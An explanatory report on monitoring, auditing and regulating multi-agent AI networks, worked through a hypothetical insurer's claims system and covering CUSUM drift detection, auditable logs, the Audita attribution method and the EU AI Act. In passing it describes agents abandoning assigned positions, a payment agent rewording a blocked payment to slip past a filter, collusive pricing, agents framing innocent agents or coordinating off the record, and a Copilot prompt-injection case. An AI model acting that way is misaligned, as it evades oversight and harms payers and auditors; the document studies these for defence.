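A network can also drift when every model, prompt and tool stays the same. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave agents a firm position on a disputed policy and questioned them over 20 rounds. In the five models tested without contact between agents, every agent kept to its side. When the agents discussed the issue, groups running on GPT-4.1 kept their opposing camps, groups on Claude Sonnet 5 partly kept them, and groups on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 abandoned them.

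The insurer would have a problem if three checking agents that should judge independently could read one another's reasons and gradually came to agree, although changing one's mind in a discussion is not a fault in itself.

Agents do not always drift in this way. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), agents with assigned cultural values discussed 15 topics and kept a running memory of the discussions. Fewer than 7% of them drifted substantially. The larger problem was that many did not express their assigned values properly even at the start, which a good initial audit could catch. But even a low rate of drift can make it likely that some agent in a network will drift. If each agent independently has a 7% chance of drifting, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is 77%.

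Safety rules can also lose their practical effect as work passes through a network. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this "constraint drift". For example, the insurer might tell its first agent to hold claims from firms under investigation. If that agent omits the warning when it summarises the file for the next agent, the rule still exists but no longer affects the payment.

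*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects much more dramatic drift, with agents beginning to drift after a median of 73 interactions and their success rate falling from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures come from a simulation whose rules the author set, not from measurements of working agents. Long experiments with real models are still uncommon. One, *Emergence World* (2026), places ten agents in a simulated world for 15 days to expose changes that short tests miss. The agents are given explicit rules against theft, violence and deception.

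### Monitoring a network as it runs

If a network can change at any time, an obvious response is to monitor it continuously. Alqithami proposes a framework that does this in four stages: it records what agents do, estimates which agents influenced which others, detects unusual shifts and intervenes.

The record is an *event ledger*, to which each agent sends a 40-byte entry at every step. The entry contains the time, the agent's identity, its reward, and short digital fingerprints of what it observed and did. An auditor can use a fingerprint to check that a stored message is the original, but nobody can read the message from the fingerprint. The design also includes signatures that expose tampering, but the experiments used an ordinary log without them.

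The framework uses the ledger to build an *influence graph*. It draws an arrow from one event to a later one if the first helps to predict the second, using a statistical method called a Granger test. It scores each agent by the paths that lead from its actions to the harmful event. A path with k arrows counts for 0.8ᵏ, so direct influence counts for more. Suppose one arrow leads from the repair firm's agent to a bad payment, and a path of three arrows leads from a checking agent to the same payment. The paths count for 0.8 and 0.8³ = 0.512, so the repair firm's agent receives 0.8/1.312, or 61%, of the responsibility, and the checking agent receives 39%. Alqithami describes the scores as similar to Shapley values, but the formula does not account for what would have happened without an agent.

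### Detecting a shift with CUSUM

To detect a shift, the framework uses CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. It adds up small deviations that would not look alarming alone. At each step t,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − μ − δ),

where Zₜ is the latest measurement, μ is its normal average and δ is an allowance for ordinary variation. If S exceeds a threshold h, the detector raises an alarm and S returns to zero.

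Suppose the insurer normally approves 80% of each day's claims. It sets an allowance of 1 percentage point and a threshold of 8. On day 5, the repair firms' agents find a wording that makes approval slightly more likely.

| Day | Claims approved | Approved − 80 − 1 | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 82% | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 79% | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 83% | +2 | 2 |
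| 6 | 84% | +3 | 5 |
| 7 | 82% | +1 | 6 |
| 8 | 85% | +4 | 10, alarm |

A rule that flagged only days above 88% would have missed the change. A lower threshold would catch it sooner but raise more false alarms. The alarm also does not identify the cause of the shift, which might be a hailstorm that produced many genuine claims.

Alqithami's version adjusts the threshold automatically, raising it after an alarm and lowering it slightly otherwise, until alarms occur at a chosen rate. This prevents a flood of false alarms, but the threshold rises after true alarms as well as false ones. If a violation becomes permanent, the threshold gradually rises until alarms are as rare as before.

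### Graded interventions

After an alarm, the framework adds up the responsibility scores over the last 25 steps and acts on the agents with the highest totals. The mildest measure is a penalty on an agent's reward. If an agent has received two penalties within 100 seconds, the framework applies a *policy patch*, a small program that blocks actions that break the rule. When it detects signs of collusion, it weakens the communication links between the agents involved. If there are three separate alerts within five minutes, it freezes all learning and brings in a person.

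These measures depend on having a lot of control over the agents. A penalty works only on an agent that keeps learning from rewards, and a language model bought from a supplier usually does not do this while in use. The insurer could send suspicious claims to a person instead. It could also block payments by its own agent, but it could not patch a repair firm's agent.

### What 87,480 simulated runs found

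Alqithami tested the framework on two simple games. In one, agents requested shares of a limited resource, and requesting close to the maximum counted as a violation. In the other, agents decided how much to pay into a common fund, and paying less than the minimum counted as a violation. The agents were small programs that learned by trial and error, not language models. The experiment took 87,480 runs across 324 combinations of settings and nine methods, and about a ninth of the runs used the full framework.

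The framework reduced violations in 96% of the settings compared with the same learning method without oversight. The median reduction was 11.9%, and total reward barely changed. In some runs, Alqithami turned 5% or 10% of the agents into deliberate troublemakers at step 200 of 2,000. The detector raised its first alarm after a median of 71 steps. When 10% of the agents were troublemakers, the framework identified a culprit with an accuracy of 0.97.

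The median delay means little without the rate of false alarms. A detector that fired at random on 1% of steps would also have a median delay of about 69 steps, and the framework's alert budget allows alarms on up to 5% of steps. The paper's theory section also gives a different median, nine steps. The accuracy figure counts only cases in which the framework produced a responsibility score. A planted troublemaker is also easier to find than an honest mistake, because the troublemaker misbehaves repeatedly. On long logs of real failures, methods for identifying the responsible step are right only about a third of the time.

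The violation rates in the resource game give a clearer picture of what the framework achieved and which part of it did the work.

| Agents | No oversight | Full framework | Patching only | Penalties only | Fixed guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.520 | 0.411 | 0.411 | 0.520 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.754 | 0.626 | 0.627 | 0.754 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.630 | 0.708 | 0 |

Violations remained very common. Nearly all of the improvement came from patching. Penalties alone had no measurable effect, although Alqithami concludes that local penalties are enough to control the network. The influence scores do seem to matter. The benefit disappeared when Alqithami removed them, presumably because the framework could no longer identify which agents to patch.

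The advantage also shrinks as networks grow. With no troublemakers, the framework reduced violations by 6.2% in a network of 200 agents and by 1.5% in a network of 500. When 5% of the 500 agents were troublemakers, it reduced violations by 4.1%.

The fixed guard in the last column is a simple rule that blocks forbidden actions. It eliminated violations in both games and produced higher total rewards. In the common-fund game with 50 agents, the average reward measure was 1.562 with the guard and 1.337 with the framework. The guard can't be used to identify which agent is responsible for a violation, but there is little need for that if no agent can break the rule.

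A fixed guard works here because every violation is a single action by a single agent. It would not have stopped the GPT-4 agents from keeping prices high, since no individual price was forbidden. Neither game tests this kind of emergent outcome, for which a network would need monitoring.

### Gaps in the theory

Granger tests measure prediction, not causation. Two checking agents may react to the same strange invoices, one always a second before the other. The first agent's vote then predicts the second's, and the influence graph may link two agents that have never communicated. If the framework acts on that link, it may patch the wrong agent.

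Alqithami's proof that false links will be very rare contains an error. The proof adds up the chances of a false link at every step, taken to be proportional to 1/t at step t, and treats the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … as equal to 1. This sum grows without limit and passes 14 within a million steps. The error looks repairable, because the proof drops a term that would make the sum converge. A more serious problem is that the proof assumes extreme test values are as rare as in a bell curve. Under the distribution the paper names, test values would exceed the recommended threshold by chance more than one time in ten, rather than the one in 100,000 claimed in the paper.

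The paper's main theorem, on how far interventions can limit violations, promises less than it appears to. It puts the long-run share of violations at no more than

αH / (λH − g),

where α is the alarm rate, H is the number of steps a penalty lasts, λ is the penalty per step and g is the most a troublemaker can gain. According to the paper's summary, this share stays below one whenever the penalty exceeds the gain. But with an alarm rate of 5% and penalties lasting 25 steps, the top of the fraction is 1.25. If the total penalty exceeds the gain by 5, the limit is 25%. If it exceeds the gain by only 1, the limit is 125%, which rules out nothing.

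These problems affect one framework, not monitoring in general. CUSUM is a well-established method, and the insurer could use it without the influence graph.

### Repeating the audit

Defenders of ordinary audits can reply that audits can be repeated. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls for a new assessment at planned intervals and after important changes, such as retraining or the discovery of a new attack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that assurance lapse automatically after a material change and that fast-changing properties be checked more often than slow-changing ones.

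This reply works well for changes the insurer makes itself, because the insurer knows when it rewords a prompt or adds an agent and can run its tests before the new version handles real claims. The workload is considerable but manageable. In a network of 20 agents that each have a 10% chance of changing in a month, about two change every month. A full audit after each change would mean about 24 audits a year. Automated tests after each change, with a full audit once or twice a year, would cost much less.

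Rechecking only the parts of a network that have changed most often can miss most later changes. When Bharti tested this policy on the tool registry, rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most often caught only about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions changed later. It caught no new servers, which made up about half of the servers with changed descriptions. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its fingerprint changes, which meant about 39 checks a day, and also rechecking the whole registry regularly. A complete monthly round would add about 630 checks a day.

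An audit can already be out of date when it appears. Bharti's own scanner had issued 747 verdicts on descriptions that were no longer current. In 379 of these cases, the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry and judged a description that had already changed.

The more basic difficulty is that a trigger for a new audit needs a signal that something has changed. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers. From 22 days onward, seven tools gave different outputs from those at the start, while every recorded version number stayed the same. A trigger based on version numbers would have missed all seven changes, though at least one was harmless, because that tool reports current conditions and its output should change. It would also miss changes that occur when agents influence one another in discussion, or when repair firms quietly change how they write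 claims.

Facchini proposes that every response identify the exact model version that produced it. This would reveal replacements, but not changes in how the network's members interact. The insurer could also test the network daily on a fixed set of old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. If approvals rise for both the test claims and the live ones, an agent or a tool has probably changed. If they rise only for live claims, the claims have probably changed, and the insurer should check whether the repair firms or the weather explain the rise.

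Models do not always give the same answer twice, so the insurer would first have to measure how much the test results vary when nothing has changed. Agents with memory might also learn to recognise the test claims, so the insurer would have to replace some of those claims regularly.

### Privacy and cost

Constant monitoring creates a detailed record of people as well as agents. The insurer's ledger would cover customers' accidents, addresses and payments, and employees might later use it for purposes nobody agreed to. Alqithami suggests replacing names with pseudonyms, keeping the list of real identities separately and deleting the original data once the fingerprints are in the ledger. But a fingerprint is useful only if someone still has the original to compare it with. If the insurer deletes a disputed invoice, nobody can use the ledger to find out what the checking agent saw.

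Storage requirements are modest by comparison. Alqithami estimates 492 megabytes for 100 agents over a million steps, which seems too low, since 100 million entries of 40 bytes take up 4 gigabytes. Even 4 gigabytes fits easily on an ordinary computer, although full messages would need far more space.

Automated checks cost more in staff than in storage. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists what they require: investment in monitoring systems, maintenance and technical skills that audit teams often lack. But they also find problems sooner and spare staff repeated requests for documents. The paper favours combining annual reviews with more frequent audits of fast-changing risks and continuous checks where automation is practical.

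*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that outside evaluators based inside a company create security risks and may see trade secrets. The paper says periodic reviews can be enough where systems change slowly, but that such cases will probably be uncommon among leading AI developers. Constant inspection already exists in other industries. US slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present, and a banking regulator keeps staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

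A car insurer's payment system probably does not justify a resident inspector. A daily run of test claims and a CUSUM chart of approvals would cost little and use data the insurer already has. More intrusive monitoring makes sense where a network can do serious harm within hours, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face could. Neither approach lets the insurer inspect the repair firms' agents. It can detect that their claims have changed, but it would need those firms' records to find out why.

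## Records that let an outsider reconstruct what happened

Even if the repair firms handed over all their logs, the insurer might not learn why their claims had changed. Developers usually keep logs to fix bugs. As Du and Chen point out, such logs don't establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries arrived or whether any are missing. These gaps don't matter much to a developer who trusts their own system, but in a dispute over money, each side has a reason to challenge the other's log.

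### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three terms in *Auditable Agents*. *Accountability*, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether a system broke a rule and who was responsible. *Auditability* means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. *Auditing* is reconstructing events from that evidence. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

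Their definition of accountability leaves out the forum and the consequences that Bovens requires. An insurer with perfect logs that no outsider may see would be auditable, but nobody could hold it to account. By Bovens's definition, the central claim is also too strong, because a regulator can demand an explanation from an insurer that has no logs and fine it for having none. The claim is more convincing when an investigator has to find out which agent, and therefore which supplier, contributed to a loss.

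### Five conditions for a usable log

Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a log must meet before an auditor can defend a verdict based on it. For the insurer, a log could fail each of them as follows:

- *Action recoverability* means that the log shows what each agent did in enough detail to reconstruct it. The entry "checking agent queried the customer database" fails, because it omits both the query and the result.
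- *Lifecycle coverage* means that the log includes retries, refusals, approvals and handoffs. Suppose a filter blocks a payment, and the payment agent rewords the description and tries again. A log that contains only the successful payment makes it look routine.
- *Policy checkability* means that the log contains the facts needed to decide whether the agents followed a rule. If a person must approve payments above $5,000, a log without approvals fails.
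- *Responsibility attribution* means that an auditor can follow an action back to whoever started it. A log fails if it shows that the payment agent sent money but not which agent asked it to.
- *Evidence integrity* means that nobody can change the log unnoticed. A database table that the insurer's staff can edit fails.

The weakest protection against tampering is a log where people can add entries but can't delete or reorder old ones. A stronger log includes in each entry a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the one before, so changing an entry invalidates every later hash. The strongest also has digital signatures, which outsiders can check without relying on the company's own system. If the company signs the log only after an incident, the signatures can't show whether the log was altered before then.

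The paper's one formal result is that if a log's format has no field for a fact that a rule depends on, an auditor cannot conclude either that the agents complied or that they broke the rule, however many events the log contains. If the insurer's log has no field for human approval, for example, an auditor may be unable to check any rule about approval. Even ten million entries wouldn't show whether a person approved the large payments, or whether the right person did.

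The result depends on which facts count as needed. Suppose a large payment requires both an approval and a photograph, and the log doesn't record approvals. If the log shows there was no photograph, an auditor can still tell that the agents broke the rule. So a missing field may make it impossible to prove compliance while still allowing an auditor to detect some violations. The framework also covers only rules that a machine can check, which excludes vague ones such as "Do not reveal anything that could identify the customer."

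### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish an Auditability Card, a short document with six questions. The first five correspond to the conditions above, and the sixth is about what happens when logs are missing. Their example is Aegis, a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run and comes from the same research group. The last column below adds what the insurer would still want to know if it used Aegis.

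| Question | Answer for Aegis | Still unknown to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does it record? | Tool calls, with full arguments, output, time and decision | What the repair firms' agents did |
| Which phases does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation | Which agent passed a claim to which |
| Which rules can an auditor check? | Configurable rules, with each decision stored beside the call | Whether the rules would catch inflated claims |
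| How far back can an auditor trace responsibility? | To the agent that made the call, and partly beyond it | Who started the chain |
| What protects the record? | Signatures and linked hashes | Who else holds a copy |
| What if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery | Where to look for other evidence |

A card like this suits a network better than a model card does, because the operator can complete it without predicting how the agents will behave. It has the same weakness as other documents companies write about themselves. An auditor could test the card by picking a random payment and asking the insurer to reconstruct it.

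### Evidence on need, cost and recovery

Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six open-source agent projects to show how far current software is from auditable. They found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. These findings are about security and relate only indirectly to logs. Many may be false alarms, because only 134 had the scanner's highest confidence rating. When the team ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automated sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

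The evidence on speed is stronger. Aegis allows each tool call, blocks it or sends it to a person, and writes a signed record of the decision. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the one to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond, so a company can't easily argue that good records would make its agents too slow.

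Some information can survive the loss of a log. A method called implicit execution tracing slightly alters each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so an auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of word fragments correctly. In a separate test with all the agents' names removed, it scored about 21% to 24% on agent-level attribution, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The operator has to set this up in advance, so it wouldn't help with a repair firm that never installed it. It also can't recover a fact that left no trace in the text, such as a missing approval.

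Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all three tools come from their own group and that they have not yet done a complete audit of one deployed system.

### Agent identifiers

An auditor can follow a chain of messages only if each agent can be identified. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes agent identifiers, markers attached to an agent's outputs or requests. The designer has to decide which outputs carry the marker, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. An identifier can also link to an "agent card" listing the agent's permissions, its tools and the companies behind it. (The A2A protocol's Agent Card is a different document.) If several people reported a scam, a regulator could look up the agent's identifier and ask the company running it to investigate or shut it down.

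The identifier should distinguish individual copies of an agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) compares this with aircraft, where an ID picks out one Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of the same type. A version number or model fingerprint can't tell copies apart because all copies from one release share it, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out. If a supplier runs ten copies of a checking agent and one has picked up a false note in its memory, the insurer needs to know which copy judged the claim. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources report includes identifiers for individual copies in its foundational controls and recommends that organisations agree in advance who is accountable for which part of the system.

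*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes an identifier that shows only that an agent was involved from a registration that also names the legal person who must answer for it.

Identifiers have limits. According to *AI Identity* (2026), anyone with a model's weights can run many copies of it, and agents often have no lasting memory that a stable identity could attach to. A credential shows what an agent is, but it doesn't guarantee what the agent will do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers might use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. Identification is also at an early stage in practice. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 agents they surveyed don't even disclose by default that they are AI.

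### How Audita reaches a verdict

Du and Chen's system, Audita, combines a protected record with a method for assigning responsibility. They designed it for AI planners that command robots, but it works in principle for any agents that exchange messages. Applied to the payment for a bumper that nobody replaced, it would go through five steps:

1. *Sign and cite.* Each agent signs its messages with a secret key, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends. The payment agent's order might cite the approvals from checking agents A and B and state the effect as "$3,000 paid to the repair firm".
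2. *Seal.* A recorder stores the messages. At regular intervals, it computes a single fingerprint for everything in the latest batch, links it to the previous fingerprint and publishes it. The insurer, the suppliers and a regulator can each keep a copy, so none of them can rewrite the history unnoticed.
3. *Gate.* After a loss, Audita follows the citations back from the payment and drops every message whose effect never reached it. If the payment agent acted on the approvals from A and B before C voted, C's approval drops out.
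4. *Grade.* Each remaining message, or required message that an agent failed to send, receives a degree of responsibility under a version of Chockler and Halpern's rule, such as 1/2 for each of three approvals when two were enough.
5. *Replay.* Audita runs the events again without the suspected cause. It reports the cause only if the loss disappears or becomes sufficiently less likely.

Audita's verdict separates whether an agent caused a loss from whether it breached a duty. If agent C skipped a required check but voted too late to matter, Audita reports the breach and finds that C did not cause the loss. If agent A followed every instruction but a forged invoice deceived it, Audita reports that A contributed to the loss but does not find it culpable. Du and Chen intend the verdict as evidence for courts and insurers, who would still decide who pays.

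Missing messages make the verdict less precise. If someone deletes B's approval from the stored record, the published fingerprint shows that something is missing. Audita then reports A's degree of responsibility as a range from 1/2 to 1, because A's vote was decisive if B never approved.

### Results on live pipelines and CulpaBench

In Du and Chen's live experiments, language models worked on school mathematics problems in a team with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. Du and Chen generated three sets of 480 cases and inserted faults into some of them. In 138 of the 145 failures they classified, a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility, so any method that names only one responsible agent would miss at least one other.

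The second test used CulpaBench, a collection of simulated incidents in a factory with several robots. Du and Chen built five main types of incident, including overdetermined accidents, preempted commands and missing stop commands, and tested 300 examples of each. The table gives each method's error, which is the total difference between the degrees of responsibility it reported and the correct ones.

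| Method | Live pipelines | CulpaBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Changing one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without its list of duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Full Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

On the live problems, a version of Audita without access to the correct answers did slightly better still, at 0.159. The full version treats every wrong answer as a breach, even when the solver fulfilled all its duties.

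CulpaBench also includes 300 accidents in which no agent was at fault. Audita assigned blame to no agent in these cases, while the language models assigned it to one every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE".

Du and Chen calculated CulpaBench's correct answers with the same definition of responsibility that Audita applies, though in separate code. Audita's perfect score therefore shows that the program works as intended, but a court might divide responsibility differently. Du and Chen based the benchmark on 42 public records of robot accidents, but none of those accidents was overdetermined, so they took the overdetermined case from legal and philosophical writing.

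The table also shows that judging culpability depends heavily on the list of duties. Without the list, Audita did worse on CulpaBench than a language model reading the log. When Du and Chen changed the duties but not the events, culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. The insurer and its suppliers would therefore have to agree on each agent's duties before anything went wrong, and a supplier might negotiate to have very few assigned to its agents.

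Audita cannot check signatures or replay events on Who&When, the older collection of finished logs. A reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41% to 51% for language models. Audita is therefore of little help to an investigator who has only ordinary logs of a failure.

### When Audita's assumptions fail

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions, and networks that span several firms will often violate them.

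*Investigators can replay events exactly.* This requires the same model weights, software and random numbers, and a server that runs one replay at a time. The insurer's suppliers probably host their own models and may retire them within a year. If exact replay is impossible, Audita repeats the events many times and compares how often the loss occurs with and without the suspected cause. To be 95% confident, it requires the observed difference to exceed a chosen margin by

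2 × √(ln 80 / 2n),

where n is the number of replays in each condition. With 100 replays, this comes to about 30 percentage points, and with 1,000, about nine. A cause that raises the chance of a loss by 20 points would usually go unreported after 100 replays. Audita's typical error here is to miss a cause, which is better than accusing the wrong agent but still leaves a victim without an answer.

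Exact calculation also becomes slow as the number of possible causes grows. A query took about one second with eight possible causes and one minute with 14, so the time roughly doubled with each added cause. At that rate, a query with 30 possible causes would take about 47 days.

Du and Chen assume that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When they tested this by moving 31% of the coordination off the record, about 15.7% of the responsibility became invisible, but Audita never assigned any agent too much blame in 1,200 trials. A verdict against an agent would still be reliable, but a verdict in its favour would mean only that the recorded evidence doesn't implicate it. For example, a log of official messages would have missed the message board that Wijk and colleagues studied. The repair firms' agents can coordinate without messages if they can learn from which claims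 the insurer pays. Du and Chen also exclude harms that build up with no definite moment of occurrence, which would include a gradual rise in repair prices.

The method assumes that nobody steals a signing key. If a thief uses agent A's key to sign a false approval, the record attributes the approval to A, and A's supplier would have trouble proving otherwise. This is the only assumption whose failure can produce a confident verdict against the wrong party, and Du and Chen do not measure how often that would happen. The exposed credentials in the Hugging Face attack show that the risk is realistic.

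The tests of Audita included dishonest agents that use their own keys. Such an agent can wait for an innocent agent's message, do something harmful and cite that message as its reason. In all 600 incidents, this made the innocent agent a real cause of the harm. Audita identified the attacker each time and never found the innocent agent culpable, because that agent had broken no duty. Forgers without a valid key did not change the verdict on the signed record, but they framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts on an unsigned copy.

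### The completeness barrier

Better records can't remove what Du and Chen call the completeness barrier. A test of misconduct that uses only the record is *sound* if it never condemns an agent that followed its duties, and *complete* if it catches every agent whose wrong answer caused harm. Du and Chen prove that no such test can be both if agents sometimes make honest mistakes.

One such mistake is enough for the proof. Suppose agent A, which checks claims, follows all its instructions but approves a claim with a skilfully forged invoice. No test can be both sound and complete in this case, because a sound test must clear A for following its duties, while a complete test must hold A responsible for the loss its wrong approval caused.

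To catch every harmful mistake without flagging good conduct, the test would have to identify which claims were false, which was already the checking agent's job. A perfect record can show that A followed its instructions, but someone has to inspect the car to find out whether the repair firm replaced the bumper.

This limit applies to auditors who use only the record, whether they are people or programs. It is also a reason for the insurer to write specific duties. An auditor can tell from a log whether an agent followed the duty "compare the invoice number with the manufacturer's list", but not whether it followed "approve only honest claims".

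### What investigators need companies to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three kinds of information that investigators need. The first is activity logs, which contain all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including any written reasoning. The second is system documentation, including the exact version and a history of changes. The third is information about tools, such as what a shopping basket contained before and after the agent used it.

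One recommendation is that companies include redacted records in the initial incident report and keep the rest for investigators who ask. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack such records because they rely on news stories and voluntary reports. In 2025, for example, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders could not tell from the public reports whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request or had recognised them and obeyed anyway.

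Many companies delete logs quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. If a driver discovered after two months that nobody had replaced her bumper, logs kept for only 30 days would already be gone, unless the insurer had kept its own copy.

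Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep logs for a default period, extend it when an investigation begins, and store logs longer for risky uses such as financial decisions. Chan and colleagues add that logs may need to be kept after the agent stops running, because its effects can be delayed or a user can start another agent with the same memory. For the insurer, a sensible minimum would be the time customers have to dispute a claim.

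### Privacy and trade secrets

Agents' logs also describe people, and Chan and colleagues warn that governments or the companies running the agents could use the logs for surveillance. They suggest collecting less where the risk is low, and limiting how many records someone can see and how much detail the records contain. A researcher might get only totals, while an investigator who wants a named customer's file would have to show a compelling need.

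*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes an identifier system in which users prove that they are verified legal entities without revealing their real identities. But to hold a dishonest repair firm to account, someone would eventually need the power to identify it.

Audita stores the contents of messages separately from the sealed record, which holds only their fingerprints. A company can encrypt the contents and later destroy the key, making them unreadable without altering the sealed record. This protects customers, but auditors can then no longer check rules that depend on those contents. The insurer could reduce this conflict between privacy and auditing by keeping approvals, times and amounts longer than photographs and addresses.

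Trade secrets cause a similar problem. A supplier may fear that full logs would show competitors how its fraud detection works, or show repair firms how to evade it. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators examine such systems on the company's premises or through restricted access. They also note that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting incidents at all, and a company that keeps good records may give its opponents evidence.

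Nian and colleagues list as unsolved the problem most relevant to the insurer, which is how several companies that each hold part of a record can reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the whole. Until someone solves it, the insurer could require each repair firm to sign its claims, publish fingerprints of its agent's logs and keep the logs for an agreed period. In a dispute, an independent examiner could open the logs and tell the insurer only what it needs to know. A large insurer could probably make this a condition of doing business, but a small one might need a law requiring repair firms to keep logs.

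## Laws and rules when agents belong to different firms

A contract that requires a repair firm to keep logs binds only the firms that signed it. Who else can demand records, order tests or shut down a network depends on who governs the agents and which laws apply.

### Three tiers of governance

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources report sorts networks into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two of their agents have in common:

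- Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent.
- Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept shared rules, which they agree among themselves or a platform sets for them.
- In *open environments*, agents meet without shared rules, and any common standards are voluntary.

| Tier | Who can demand records | Who can demand tests | Who can order a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
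| Singular | The organisation, for every agent | The organisation, for the whole network | The organisation, for every agent |
| Federated | Each firm for its own agents, and for others' as far as the shared rules allow | Each firm for its own agents, and all of them jointly if the rules require it | Each firm for its own agents, and the platform if it has the power to pause activity |
| Open | Each firm for its own agents only | Each firm for its own agents, against imitations of the others | Each firm for its own agents only |

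The insurer's own four agents belong to the singular tier. Three came from outside suppliers, but the report treats an organisation and its vendor as jointly running one agent. This somewhat overstates the insurer's control, because it can stop using a supplier's agent but can inspect it only as far as the contract allows.

Under federated governance, a firm often can't undo what its agent has done. In one of the report's examples, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers and later cuts the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its limit only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can't cancel the deal alone and must use the marketplace's dispute process. A waiting period before payments become final would help here and when an insurer pays a false claim.

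The repair firms' agents are harder to assign to a tier. The report puts Allianz's claims agents in the federated tier, assuming that customers have accepted the company's terms. But customers who can't be relied on to follow the terms belong in the open tier. A dishonest repair firm would therefore belong in the open tier even if it had signed the insurer's contract.

In the open tier, an agent can cheat and return under a new identity. If a failure spreads through several marketplaces and tool directories, no single operator can stop it, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted everyone's business. The report makes no policy recommendations and leaves questions of legal doctrine to lawyers and regulators.

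### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act's duties fall mainly on the *provider* (usually the supplier) and *deployer* (the operator) of an "AI system". According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), lawmakers chose to regulate systems rather than particular architectures so that they wouldn't have to keep updating the definition. The Act therefore has no separate legal category for agents. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems.

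The Act's logging and supply-chain duties cover only high-risk systems and do not apply yet. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's separate transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm.

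Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption suits networks poorly, because their behaviour can drift without any change in design.

The hypothetical insurer would probably never owe these duties for its claims network. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026), a consolidated text of the Act, lists only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk insurance uses. Car-repair claims aren't on the list, and neither are health claims handled by a private insurer.

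### A high-risk network under the Act

Suppose a health insurer sets its prices with three risk-scoring agents from three suppliers. The Act treats the insurer as a provider if it has put general-purpose agents to this high-risk use. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines also apply the high-risk category to interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The Act could therefore treat the three agents as one system and hold one firm answerable for it.

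Several of the duties would then cover interaction. The technical documentation must describe how the system interacts with AI systems outside it, which a model card doesn't require. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors from its interaction with people or other systems. The staff who oversee it must be able to stop it, and a deployer with reason to think it presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the authorities.

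The system must also log events automatically. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months, although insurers and other financial institutions keep them under the rules for financial records. An authority can demand the provider's logs if it gives reasons, but the logging articles don't give an injured customer that right.

The Act also doesn't specify which events between agents the logs must contain. It lists minimum fields, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, the logs must help to identify risks and monitor operation. A log that recorded each price but not what the three agents told one another might be inadequate, but the Act doesn't explicitly prohibit it.

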